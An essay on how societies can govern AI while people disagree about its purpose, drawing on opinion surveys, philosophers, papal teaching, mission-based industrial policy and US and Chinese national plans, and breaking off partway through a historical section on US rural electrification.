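# Governing AI without first agreeing what it is for

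## The question, and how much people disagree about AI's purpose

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the laws, technical standards, company policies and public bodies that shape how people build and use AI systems. Under some proposals, a society would first decide what AI should achieve, then derive its rules, spending and limits from that decision. Legislatures have mostly not waited for that. The European Union, China and several American states already have AI laws, and the people who live under them want very different things from AI. The practical question is which ways of governing AI still work when people continue to disagree about its purpose.

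People can disagree about what AI should be used for even when they agree on the facts. A country might argue over whether software should sentence convicted criminals, with everyone agreeing that the software is less biased and more consistent than human judges. Some would want to adopt it for those reasons. Others would still object because they think a sentence should come from a fellow citizen who can give reasons the defendant understands and who answers for the decision. Better studies of the software would not settle the dispute, since both sides already accept the evidence. The example comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, an essay by the Oxford philosopher Tasioulas (2022). He contrasts it with cancer diagnosis, where he expects people to care about accuracy and hardly mind whether the diagnosis comes from a machine or a doctor.

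Tasioulas's court is imaginary, but people report something similar about their own jobs. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models, had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. For each of 14 work tasks, respondents judged how well AI could do it and said how much AI involvement they would want in it in their own job. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as a person at research. Respondents rated AI highest on research and data analysis, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in that part of their own work. The better people thought AI was at a task, the more willing they were to have it involved. Some of the resistance may therefore fade as the tools improve, but some of it looks like the objection to the robot judge.

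### Ends, means, rules and procedures

An end, or purpose, is what people want a technology or policy to bring about. A means is whatever they use to achieve it. A rule requires, permits or forbids an action. A procedure is the steps people follow to make, apply and change rules. In the sentencing case, the end might be just punishment, less crime, or both. The software is a means, "a human judge must sign every sentence" is a rule, and the parliamentary vote that adopted the rule is part of a procedure. Two legislators can vote for the signature rule for unrelated reasons, one because she distrusts the software and the other because he thinks punishment is a matter between citizens. Legislators can also agree entirely about the end and still disagree about the rule.

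People draw the line between means and ends in different places. A treasury official may see the human judge as an expensive means to consistent sentences. For Tasioulas, judgment by someone who stands in a relation of reciprocity with the accused is part of the rule of law, so replacing the judge with a better-performing machine changes the end as well as the means. An official who calls this dispute technical is already assuming that the judge is only a means.

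### Three kinds of disagreement

People who argue about AI may disagree about facts, about how to rank values they share, or about ends.

Disagreements about facts are the easiest to picture. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 36% of US adults said China was ahead of the United States in developing AI, 12% said the United States was ahead, 18% called them about equal and 33% were not sure. That question has at least a rough answer, and better measurement ought to bring people's views closer together.

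Measurement helps much less when people disagree about how to rank different considerations. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the accused will flee or reoffend, but also weighs how grave the charge is and what detention would do to the accused's dependants. Tasioulas criticises the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, for treating bail as basically a matter of prediction. In his view such values are often incommensurable, meaning they can't be added up on a single scale, so some decisions are plainly worse than others but no one decision is best. If he is right, two careful judges can rank the same considerations differently in the same case without either making a mistake.

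Disagreement about ends goes further, because the parties want different things. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels contrasts an early OpenAI mission statement, which called AI "an extension of individual human wills", with the demand by China's internet regulator that generated content embody "core socialist values". He also quotes Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, who thinks that French and American values differ in small but important ways. Gardels concedes that he is simplifying. A company's mission statement and a regulator's decree are also poor guides to what Californians or Chinese citizens want, so the contrast is better evidence of disagreement between institutions than between populations.

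Deep disagreement here means disagreement that would survive shared facts and full discussion, because the parties hold different values or rank them differently. Most disputes about AI mix it with factual disagreement. A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether the dispute would end if the factual question were settled. If economists proved that every worker displaced by AI could live comfortably on a public income, someone worried about rent would be reassured. Tasioulas would still be at least partly worried, because he thinks people get achievement and participation from work, and that a payment they receive passively would replace neither unless art, friendship, play or religion could fill the gap.

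### A technology with no single function

Economists call a technology general-purpose when people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it leads its adopters to further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that writers increasingly put AI in this class, and survey data on its use are consistent with that. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults taken in February, found that 49% use chatbots. Among all adults, 42% use them to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship, while 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. The same product often serves all these purposes.

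Regulators usually judge a product by its function. An inspector can ask whether a smoke alarm detects smoke, or whether a drug lowers blood pressure and at what risk, and the answer more or less settles whether the product can be sold. There is no equivalent question for a chatbot, because the same model can write a short story, where confident invention is welcome, and answer a question about drug doses, where it is dangerous. A rule for the model itself therefore affects both novelists and nurses, unlike a rule limited to one use.

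No single use dominates among people who like the technology, either. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The interviews took place over a week in December 2025, and Claude then sorted each answer under one main heading. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted to do better work, followed by personal growth and wellbeing (13.7%), help with organising life (13.5%) and more free time (11.1%). Financial independence, solving society's problems, starting a business, learning and creative work each drew under 10%. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so the sample includes few people who dislike AI, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears.

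### Five tests of governing well

If people disagree about what AI should be for, they will also disagree about whether a way of governing it serves the right purpose. We therefore compare the approaches using five other tests.

1. Decisions get made while the disagreement lasts. A method that cannot yield a rule until everybody agrees fails, however considerate it is.
2. The method prevents serious harm or repairs it. People can want a remedy for an injured patient without sharing any view of what medical AI is ultimately for.
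3. The losers accept the result. They may loathe it and campaign to reverse it, but they obey it in the meantime and fight it through ordinary channels.
4. People can undo mistakes. Repeal on paper is not enough if hospitals and schools have come to depend on the thing by then.
5. AI's direction is not left to whoever moves first. When nobody decides the matter openly, a technology still acquires a default purpose, meaning the use it comes to serve because somebody built it that way and everyone else adapted.

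Social media is the usual cautionary example for the fifth test. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say the platforms presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, and by the time it was clear that ranking and moderating posts involved many value judgments, network effects had made the companies very hard to avoid. They think AI developers could repeat this, since developers already decide what a model refuses and recommends while describing the result as alignment with "human values".

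The five tests can conflict. A quick decision may leave the losers unheard, while two years of hearings may let the first company to ship a product dominate the field. The tests are not neutral either. Someone who believes that machine sentencing degrades everyone it touches will not count it as a success that she has learned to live with it. Tasioulas makes a similar point against the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that when people reasonably disagree about ethical truth, nobody should use beliefs about it as premises for justifying political arrangements. Tasioulas replies that respect for disagreement is itself an ethical commitment that someone has to defend. The five tests need defending too. The best defence is probably the modest one that people with opposed ends have reason to want most of what the tests require, since none of them knows who will lose the next vote.

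### Where agreement is wide

People largely agree about values in general. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens about what he calls public values, the goals that nearly everyone in a political community endorses. John P. Nelson, who co-wrote a book about innovation with Bozeman, reports the results in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). More than nine in ten backed free speech and religious freedom, physical liberty, equal civil rights, equality between the sexes, and safety from physical harm. More than eight in ten backed privacy, economic opportunity, access to health care, and safeguards for minorities. Nelson doesn't give the survey's date or wording, and its subject was American society at large, not AI.

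Nelson himself thinks agreement on such general principles means little until someone applies them. He points out that nearly everyone supports fairness, yet Americans have fought for decades over affirmative action in hiring and college admissions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found similar disagreement about what truthfulness means. They read answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, whom an earlier project had asked to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI language model should always behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter requested, at 49%. But some of them meant claims with sources, some meant the views of experts, and some meant a willingness to voice unpopular opinions. A model that satisfied people who wanted expert views could easily fail those who wanted unpopular opinions. The percentages are approximate, because two people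 who independently sorted a sample of the answers by value agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

People also agree about some particular uses of AI. For the Pew survey *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in each of ten areas. Some 74% said it should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, 70% in searching for financial crimes and 66% in developing new medicines. Majorities said it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God (73%), judging whether two people could fall in love (66%) and deciding how to govern the country (60%). Support for the favoured uses was lower among people with less schooling. For example, 85% of those with postgraduate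 degrees wanted AI to play some role in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school diploma or less.

Medical uses were also a popular choice in Anthropic's American survey. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer, while 36% chose helping people with disabilities.

People who answered "no role" may still oppose a ban. Someone can think that AI should not advise people about God and also that the state should not stop it from doing so. But people do agree on some prohibitions. Nelson cites the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, in which Congress outlawed sharing sexually explicit images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Legislators could vote for it without agreeing on what image generators are for.

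### Where it breaks

The widest gaps between countries appear in a survey that Ipsos (2026) ran for Google in September and October 2025, with roughly 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries. Ipsos asked whether AI in the workplace will help workers by creating new jobs and ways of working, or hurt them by eliminating jobs and disrupting industries. It also asked part of each national sample how excited they were about particular uses of AI, from "extremely" to "not at all". The table gives percentages for seven selected columns, and its rows on particular uses combine "extremely" and "very" excited.

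| | All 21 countries | US | France | Germany | Japan | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at work will help workers | 50 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 69 | 63 | 73 |
| Excited about AI in finding medicines | 45 | 32 | 31 | 49 | 27 | 56 | 72 |
| Excited about AI in national defence | 29 | 12 | 17 | 32 | 15 | 50 | 58 |
| Excited about virtual therapists | 28 | 10 | 16 | 26 | 16 | 51 | 63 |

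People's disagreement about AI and work is first of all about what will happen. An American who expects AI to hurt workers and a Nigerian who expects it to help them may want the same thing for workers, and each may be right about their own economy. Ipsos allowed no middle answer on jobs, so people who think AI will help some workers and hurt others, surely a common view, had to pick a side. This partly explains the even split across the 21 countries. A second question comes closer to showing how people rank goals. When asked to choose between advancing science through AI and protecting the industries it may affect, 58% chose science and 41% chose protection, according to Ipsos's summary.

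People can be hopeful about AI's effect on the economy without being excited about particular uses of it. Japanese respondents, for example, were far more confident than Germans that AI will help workers, but far less excited about each of the three uses in the table.

Americans disagree with each other, and with people in other countries, about using AI for companionship and emotional support. In Pew's 2025 survey, 46% saw at least a small role for AI in mental health support and 36% saw none. Therapy and relief from loneliness ranked at the bottom of the 17 hopes in the Anthropic poll. Among the Claude users in the worldwide interviews, by contrast, growth, wellbeing and support made up the second-largest group of wishes. But those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. In the answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied,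 some respondents wanted chatbots to seem more human and others wanted them to seem less human. Respondents also disagreed about whether chatbots should have more or fewer guardrails, the built-in limits on what they will say.

Even close allies disagree about military use. A third of Germans were very or extremely excited about AI in national defence, against 17% of the French and 12% of Americans. "Excited" is an awkward word here, because a respondent who thinks military AI is a grim necessity has no good answer to choose. The results also don't show which military uses people had in mind. A single figure for "national defence" covers both software that schedules repairs and drones that choose their own targets, which raise different objections.

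Few Americans think AI is advancing too slowly, but many think it is important for their country to lead in developing it. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. When Pew surveyed another 3,488 adults in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. If both polls describe the same public, at least four in ten Americans think AI is moving too fast and also think it at least somewhat important that their country lead. These people hold two values that conflict, and neither poll asked them which should take priority.

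Support for slowing AI development falls further when people have to choose among remedies. Anthropic asked what should happen to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest and let people choose three answers. The most common were holding companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%), while 27% chose slowing development for safety. People who didn't choose a slowdown may still support one, but many of those who find the pace too fast apparently put other measures first.

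People agree more that the government should have a role in AI than on how large that role should be. In the same survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. But when Anthropic asked about eight areas separately, majorities supported more than a minimal government role only in privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). Some people who support regulation in general may therefore oppose most specific regulations. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, also published figures showing divided views on federal regulation, with 41% of Americans expecting it not to go far enough, 27% expecting it to go too far, and more than a third unsure.

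### Who disagrees with whom

Party explains less of this than an American reader might expect. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want government involvement in AI (79% to 68%) and to fear job losses (67% to 62%). These gaps are modest for American politics, and Anthropic's other results also varied little by party, region and education. Anthropic, like Google in the case of the Ipsos survey, is a developer with an interest in how the public sees AI, though neither company obviously gains from a finding that most people fear for their jobs.

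Broader values do not sort people neatly by their opinion of AI either. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, who had said whether they thought AI was good or bad for humanity. It grouped them into eleven profiles based on their values and social position, not their opinions of AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49% in the least favourable profile to 62% in the most favourable, and most of the variation was within profiles. Secular reasoning was associated with approval of AI among one group of moderate pluralists, and possibly with disapproval among people who trust institutions and join civic groups. The best single predictor in the pooled sample was general optimism about science and technology. Because the disagreement does not divide people into two clear camps, it would be hard to settle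 through negotiation between leaders of each side.

Asking whether AI is good or bad for humanity does not show what people want it to do, and even the more specific polls do not show whether people disagree deeply. Deep disagreement is by definition what remains after people share the facts and talk things through, and none of these respondents had done that. Nelson warns that opinions about a new technology can shift quickly as people learn about it, while their underlying values change slowly. He recommends forums in which citizens study a technology and argue about it before giving a view. Until people have done this, nobody can say how much of the gap between Americans (29%) and Nigerians (73%) would close.

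Tasioulas adds a different worry, which more discussion would not remove. People's preferences can rest on prejudice, false information or adaptation to bad circumstances, and counting them does not settle what people ought to want.

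## Frameworks that settle the purpose first

Supporters of frameworks that settle AI's purpose first know that citizens disagree about it. They usually answer that if a government declines to name a purpose, engineers, investors or foreign rivals will choose one for it.

### The argument that not choosing is choosing

Every rule or measurement serves some end. When engineers at a video service write software that decides what viewers see next, they have to choose something for it to maximise, such as minutes watched, subscriptions, or how viewers rate the evening a week later. Their choice reflects a view of what the service is for. A legislature that stays out of the matter leaves that choice to the engineers and to the investors who judge them on revenue. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical letter on AI, Pope Leo XIV (2026) concludes more generally that nobody can treat AI as morally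 neutral, because choosing what to measure and what to ignore sets priorities.

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that machines can "embody specific forms of power and authority". One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed after the Second World War. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973 while output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers. The researchers wanted an efficient way to pick tomatoes, and the structure of Californian farming changed without anyone openly deciding that it should.

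Brian Boyd makes the same argument about AI in his 2024 New Atlantis essay *Why We Need Amistics for AI*. He writes that Americans let a technology develop unguided and then compose an "ethics of" whatever results. He borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that power lies with the people who decide which options everyone else can choose from. In his example, a parent has a son who hates taking Ritalin and is bored at school. A chatbot trained on widely held values steered the parent towards the doctor, then towards asking what a good day at school would look like. Boyd doubts that any large company would let its chatbot tell the parent to take the boy out of school altogether. A parent who relied on the chatbot might never notice that the option was missing.

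The philosopher Sasha Mudd worries about the habits people form when others choose for them. In an October 2026 essay for *Aeon*, Mudd contrasts David Hume, who thought reason finds the means to whatever people already want, with Immanuel Kant, who thought reason can also judge whether a want is worth having. Developers who equate intelligence with optimisation side with Hume, and Mudd fears that their customers will stop asking "what ends deserve our allegiance". In an earlier *Prospect* column, Mudd warned that if people value intelligence only for its answers, they will see no reason to work anything out slowly. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, praises the *Aeon* essay's account of both philosophers but disagrees with its conclusion. Downes adds that Hume's passions include a moral sense, which Mudd should have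 discussed. If so, people can follow Hume and still find some ends unworthy, although they would need some occasion to think about them.

Pressure also comes from abroad. Leo describes companies and states racing for larger datasets and more powerful algorithms to gain commercial or geopolitical dominance. A government that has not declared what AI is for has little basis for resisting the demand to keep up.

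The argument shows that nobody can keep AI neutral by staying silent. It gives much less support to the claim that a whole society must agree on an end before it writes rules. Legislators can reject a company's default without adopting a national purpose, for example by forbidding video services from maximising children's viewing time. If an official purpose turns out badly, everyone has to live with it, which may not be true of a market default. Whether consumers can escape a default depends on how many different products they can choose from, and MacIntyre would say there are fewer than there seem.

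The New Atlantis has also published an essay that takes the opposite view to Boyd's and endorses Vice President J. D. Vance's remark in Paris that the future of AI "will be won by building". On this view, nobody can write abstract rules for using AI well and then impose them on its developers. That is a fair warning against settling everything in advance, but it leaves the developers' own purposes in place. In *Beyond Regulation*, the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt notes a difficulty for both sides, which is that new technologies may change what people value. A purpose chosen today might look odd to people who have lived with AI for twenty years, though AI itself may have given them their new values.

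### The common good

Leo offers the most complete of the current purpose-first frameworks. Its purpose is the common good, which he takes from the Catholic Church's Second Vatican Council (1962–65). The council defined it as the social conditions that allow people, as groups or individuals, to reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. He adds that the common good is more than the sum of individual benefits and more than the overlap of private interests. Adding up what AI does for each citizen would therefore not measure it.

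He gets from this purpose to policy through principles the Church has developed since Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labour. One, subsidiarity, is that decisions should rest as close as possible to the people they affect. Popes used to apply it mainly to the state. Leo XIV thinks the highest level in digital life is now the companies that control access and visibility, so he applies it to them and asks for independent checks, transparency about algorithms and ways to appeal. Another principle is that the earth's goods are meant for everyone, so he calls for data to be managed as a shared good. He also wants robust legal frameworks and supports age limits for children online.

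In paragraph 110 he writes that "merely regulating" AI "is insufficient" and that people must "disarm" it, by which he means freeing it from the race for dominance and from monopoly control, and opening it to debate. His final test, in paragraph 129, comes from John Paul II and asks whether AI makes human life "more human" in every aspect and more worthy of man.

In paragraph 62, he concedes that people differ in ideology and interests, but argues that they can still reach a set of basic agreements through discussion and build a shared vision on them. He also insists that people must be able to discuss openly the ethical frameworks that developers build into AI, because he thinks making AI more moral is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". His biblical model is Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section, in contrast to the builders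 of Babel, who had one language and one direction.

But some of the vision is not open to negotiation. Leo calls commitment to the common good non-negotiable for Christians, and he quotes Pope Francis's view that society must submit to the truth of human dignity. He also rejects the view that human limits are defects for technology to remove. Transhumanists, who hope technology will take people beyond those limits, can join the dialogue, but it is hard to see how they could change its outcome. They could reasonably reply that they too want human fulfilment.

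The test question is also hard to apply. An insurer might replace its claims clerks with software. Leo says that technology should relieve people of repetitive work, which favours the software. But he also says that protecting employment must remain the general rule and that payments to people without work cannot be the only response. Two bishops could therefore reach different answers without either misreading him. Leo seems to accept this, since he writes that no single model suits every place and that countries and localities must find their own solutions. His standard is much firmer in some cases. If the insurer's software rejects claimants who have no way to appeal, for example, it fails whatever its benefits.

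### Missions and conditions on public money

The economist Mariana Mazzucato (2025) argues in *Directing Growth* that governments should choose goals for the economy rather than for any one technology. She uses "mission" to mean a public goal that involves many industries without prescribing how they reach it. One of her examples is a European Union target to cut plastic litter at sea by at least half by 2030. Chemists, fishing fleets and packaging firms can all contribute, and so could a company that trains AI to find waste in satellite images. Officials can set this target without deciding what AI is for.

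In Mazzucato's design, boards drawn from several ministries set the direction and measure progress, and governments involve unions and civil society from the start. Governments then pursue the mission mostly through money. They can offer grants, loans, guaranteed prices and large public orders, and write conditions into the contracts, such as a requirement to share knowledge. She thinks governments have been too generous in giving support without conditions. She notes that the US government invests more than $40 billion a year in health innovation, yet the price of drugs does not reflect the public's contribution. Between 2007 and 2016, 19 large American drug companies spent $297 billion buying back their own shares, equivalent to 61% of what they spent on research and development. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute make a similar argument about AI in *AI’s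 existential crisis* (2026), saying that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more than promises of growth.

Companies that dislike a mission can decline the money. Mazzucato calls this "picking the willing", as opposed to "picking winners". Taxpayers cannot opt out of funding it, and people who reject the goal can only campaign against it or against the government.

Even when people agree on a policy's purpose, disagreement about ends tends to come back when officials write the conditions. In 2023 the US Commerce Department told companies seeking more than $150 million in semiconductor grants to submit plans for child care. The columnist Ezra Klein, who wanted the factories built, complained that officials were loading too many goals onto an already difficult project. Supporters replied that factories could not recruit parents without child care, which made it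 a means to the same end.

Grant conditions also bind only those who need the money. The largest AI developers raise most of their capital privately, so a government that relied on grants would have far more influence over a university laboratory or a small medical company than over the firms whose products most people use. It could influence those firms by buying from them, or through tax and regulation, which Mazzucato also counts among the tools for pursuing a mission.

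### National programmes

In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued guidelines for its "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Ministries and provinces write their own plans based on the guidelines, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, coordinates them.

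The percentages are precise, but they measure how widely AI is used rather than what it achieves. If 90% of clinics adopt AI agents, officials will have met their target whether or not patients recover sooner. The State Council describes the society it wants much more loosely, in terms such as collaboration between people and machines and benefits that everyone shares. A provincial official with a deadline will probably be tempted to count installations, because they are far easier to count than shared benefits.

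Provinces may adapt the programme to local conditions, which leaves room for administrative disagreement. Citizens who think AI has no place in a clinic or a school have fewer ways to object, because China has no competitive national elections or independent trade unions. They may comply without accepting the policy, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

The stated aim of US AI policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. President Donald Trump set this aim in an executive order in January 2025. In July the White House followed the order with *America's AI Action Plan*, which contains more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and international affairs. Its recommendations include faster permits for data centres and the export of American AI systems to allies.

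The plan also proposed using federal money to discourage dissent from its purpose. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and limit awards where those rules might make the funding less effective. It also recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". Whoever applies that test has to decide what counts as an unbiased answer, so the dispute about values continues in federal contracting. States kept their power to legislate, however. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI.

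Every country could reach 90% adoption, but only one can be dominant, so each gain by a rival makes dominance harder to reach and becomes a reason to go faster. The goal gives officials clear guidance on chips and power stations but almost none on whether a school should use a chatbot. "Human flourishing" might have guided them on that question, but the order didn't define it. Many Americans want their country to lead and also think that AI is moving too fast, and the plan in effect settled that conflict for them.

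Both governments decided quickly, without waiting for agreement. An American president can also drop a purpose quickly. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI. The next president could revoke Trump's, but by then companies will have built data centres and power plants, which an executive order can't remove.

### Public values

John P. Nelson and Barry Bozeman hold that a society has already settled many of its purposes and only needs to consult them. Bozeman defines public values, in a passage Nelson quotes in Issues in Science and Technology, as a society's consensus on the rights and benefits citizens should have, what they owe society, the state and each other, and the principles that should guide governments and their policies. No single act sets these values, and researchers find them in constitutions, major laws, court decisions, speeches, songs, and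 surveys such as Bozeman's.

The two men use a list of nine values for new technologies: civil liberties, equal rights, democratic governance, the rule of law, national security, public safety, widely shared prosperity, public health and environmental health. A regulator would assess how an AI system affects each one. Nelson also wants judges to treat these values as part of the public interest when they resolve disputes, and companies to build them into their ethics offices.

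He grants that people disagree about what the values mean in particular cases. The best reply on his behalf is that much of the interpretation already exists in law. Americans created the Food and Drug Administration in response to dangerous medicines and adulterated food, and the highway safety agency out of shared dismay at traffic deaths. When a company offers software that reads X-rays, officials can use statutes and decades of decisions about how much evidence a medical product needs, instead of debating the meaning of public health from the beginning.

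That reply is convincing for medical software. It is weaker for a question Nelson raises, whether firms may use management software to record and extract what their workers know. Widely shared prosperity seems to favour the workers, but a firm could argue that cheaper goods spread prosperity too, and no statute has settled the matter in the way that drug law settles what evidence a pill needs. The list helps most where legislators have already argued about something similar. Nelson also says that public values emerge from politics, negotiation and compromise. If so, some of today's consensus on drug safety may be a result of the law, and the people who passed it had to act without that consensus.

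A citizen who rejects one of the nine values is in a small minority and will usually lose. Far more people accept all nine but object to how they have been applied, and for them Nelson suggests experiments by the states, citing Texas, which prohibits developing AI for discriminatory purposes, and Colorado, which adopted broad limits on high-risk systems. Colorado also shows how support can shrink once people see the details. Its legislature passed the law in 2024, but after businesses objected to the duties it would impose, it voted in 2025 to postpone the law before it took effect.

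### Choice by each community

Boyd would give the decision to groups small enough to share an idea of the good life. He takes the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, where it means a culture's choices about which technologies to adopt. His model is the Amish, who weigh each new device, from roller skates to power tools, against the *Ordnung*, their rule of life. One Amish community may accept what another refuses. Boyd admires their awareness that they are choosing more than he admires any particular choice they make.

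He contrasts this with an attempt to find values for everybody. Researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute, funded by OpenAI, had a chatbot interview about 500 people about how ChatGPT should answer contentious questions. The chatbot asked why they held their views until it could write each underlying value on a "card", and participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. 89% of participants agreed that the result represented their value fairly, even where another had ranked above it. Boyd calls this probably the best proposal of its kind, but he objects that the company still frames the alternatives and that some values cannot be reconciled. He would prefer several AIs, each grounded in one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism, and chatbots that ask which tradition a user belongs to before answering some moral questions.

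A community can make its choice effective without passing a law. Boyd observes that parents of his generation find it much easier to refuse a child a smartphone when the child's friends don't have one either. Families can therefore make refusing easier by agreeing to do it together, and school boards and congregations can organise agreements of this kind.

People who disagree can in principle join a different community, but they may lose their family and friends by leaving. Baptised Amish adults who defy the *Ordnung* can face shunning. Children have no vote and can't easily leave. Boyd calls for communities to "live and let live" when their views differ, but says little about people who disagree with their own community.

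He is more open about another difficulty, that many decisions fall to groups with no common purpose. He doubts that even the superintendent of a public school district can have a coherent vision of education, because the office answers to too many groups. For such cases he recommends rebuilding communities, and points to federalism and to subsidiarity, the principle Leo also relies on. But rebuilding communities could take generations, and the superintendent has to decide about chatbots before the next school year.

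Some effects of AI also cross community boundaries. A town can keep chatbots out of its schools, but it cannot keep automation out of the wider job market or stop strangers from making fake videos of its residents. Boyd recognises this problem for weapons, and wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that kill, which only states can enact. The Amish have also needed an outside authority. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court exempted their children from compulsory schooling after the eighth grade. Communities can choose differently only if some wider authority protects their right to do so, and its members have to agree on that protection even if they agree on nothing else.

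### Vague ends and precise ends

Supporters of a purpose can usually find a wording that nearly everyone accepts. Nelson's example is the one-sentence statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. A hundred prominent scientists, executives and others agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nelson asks how such a sentence would reduce the risk. One signatory could cite it to support an international treaty, and another to justify a faster national programme that kept cautious companies ahead.

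Precise wording gives officials something to act on, and it also lets people work out what they will lose. A hospital administrator may support "widely shared prosperity" until a regulator explains that it means retraining clerks at the hospital's expense. Some people object out of self-interest, and others because they discover from the details that they had always meant something else by the words.

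Some precise goals cause little disagreement. Few people would object to a measurable target for reducing plastic in the sea or curing a particular cancer. Opponents of such goals mostly argue about cost and method, so officials can start work. Mazzucato's missions suit these cases well but are a poor fit for the robot judge, where people object to the end itself. A ministry that set a target for machine sentencing would have taken one side of that dispute.

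When governments and communities did settle on something precise, a body with the authority to decide, such as a cabinet or a church district, overruled some of the people involved instead of waiting for everyone to agree. Whether those people accept the decision depends less on the purpose than on whether they can vote, sue or leave. Purpose-first frameworks do better at preventing whoever moves first from setting AI's direction, because an announced purpose gives opponents a text to quote and officials to hold responsible. The Californian farmworkers had no announcement to contest, and by the time lawyers acting for them sued the university in 1979, growers had been using the harvesters for well over a decade.

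## What electricity, nuclear power and the internet show about stated purposes

The United States has already governed technologies that Americans expected to change most of life, and it stated purposes for them at very different times. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the federal government did not take up the aim of getting electricity to farms until more than fifty years later. Congress made a commercial nuclear industry a national goal before the country had a commercial reactor. The government gave the internet's main American backbone a narrow purpose at the start and later dropped that purpose.

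### Electricity

For decades, Americans regulated electricity without saying what people should use it for. Insurers, engineers and architects agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897, largely because bad wiring was burning buildings down. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions authority over electric companies, and most other states copied them. A company typically received a local monopoly, and in exchange the commission controlled its prices and supervised its service. Commissioners could judge whether a rate was fair without deciding whether power was better used to light a shop or run a tram. But they seldom made a company build lines where it expected to lose money.

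In 1935 only 10.9% of American farms had power from a central station, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, the official history of the Rural Electrification Administration, which later financed rural lines. The share was 47.5% in Washington and 5.5% in Montana, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Engineers had been able to send power 100 miles since 1915, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station. The obstacle was money, because utilities estimated that a line to a farm could cost $2,000 a mile, the Richmond Fed notes, and each mile would reach few customers. Many companies asked farmers to pay for the line and then charged them more for electricity than they charged customers in town.

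President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order in May 1935. The order ran to less than two pages and did not promise power to every farm. Roosevelt issued it under a law for relieving unemployment, so the agency was at first supposed to hire unemployed people. Its first head, the engineer Morris Cooke, needed skilled workers and wanted to make loans, and by August Roosevelt had agreed to turn the agency into a lender.

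The utilities proposed to borrow the money themselves. Their committee told Cooke that "rural electrification is a social rather than an economic problem", and that very few farms that needed electricity for major work lacked it. At the time 89% of farms had no central power. The two sides disagreed about both the facts and what electricity was for. On the facts, Cooke had published a study in 1933 showing that companies could build rural lines for $300 to $1,500 a mile less than they claimed, and he pointed out that in the Mississippi Valley seven farms had a car for every one that had electricity. On the purpose, the companies had already reached most of the customers worth having if electricity was a product like any other, but they had barely started if every household ought to have it.

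Congress took Cooke's side in the Rural Electrification Act of 1936. It authorised $40 million a year in loans, told the agency to prefer public bodies and nonprofit cooperatives over companies, and divided half the money among the states in proportion to their number of farms without power. Farmers then formed cooperatives, usually paying $5 each to join, and the agency was likely to approve a loan if they could sign up three members for each mile of line. Remote households still missed out. When a Georgia cooperative told one farmer that an extension would cost him $165, he spent $50 moving his house next to the line.

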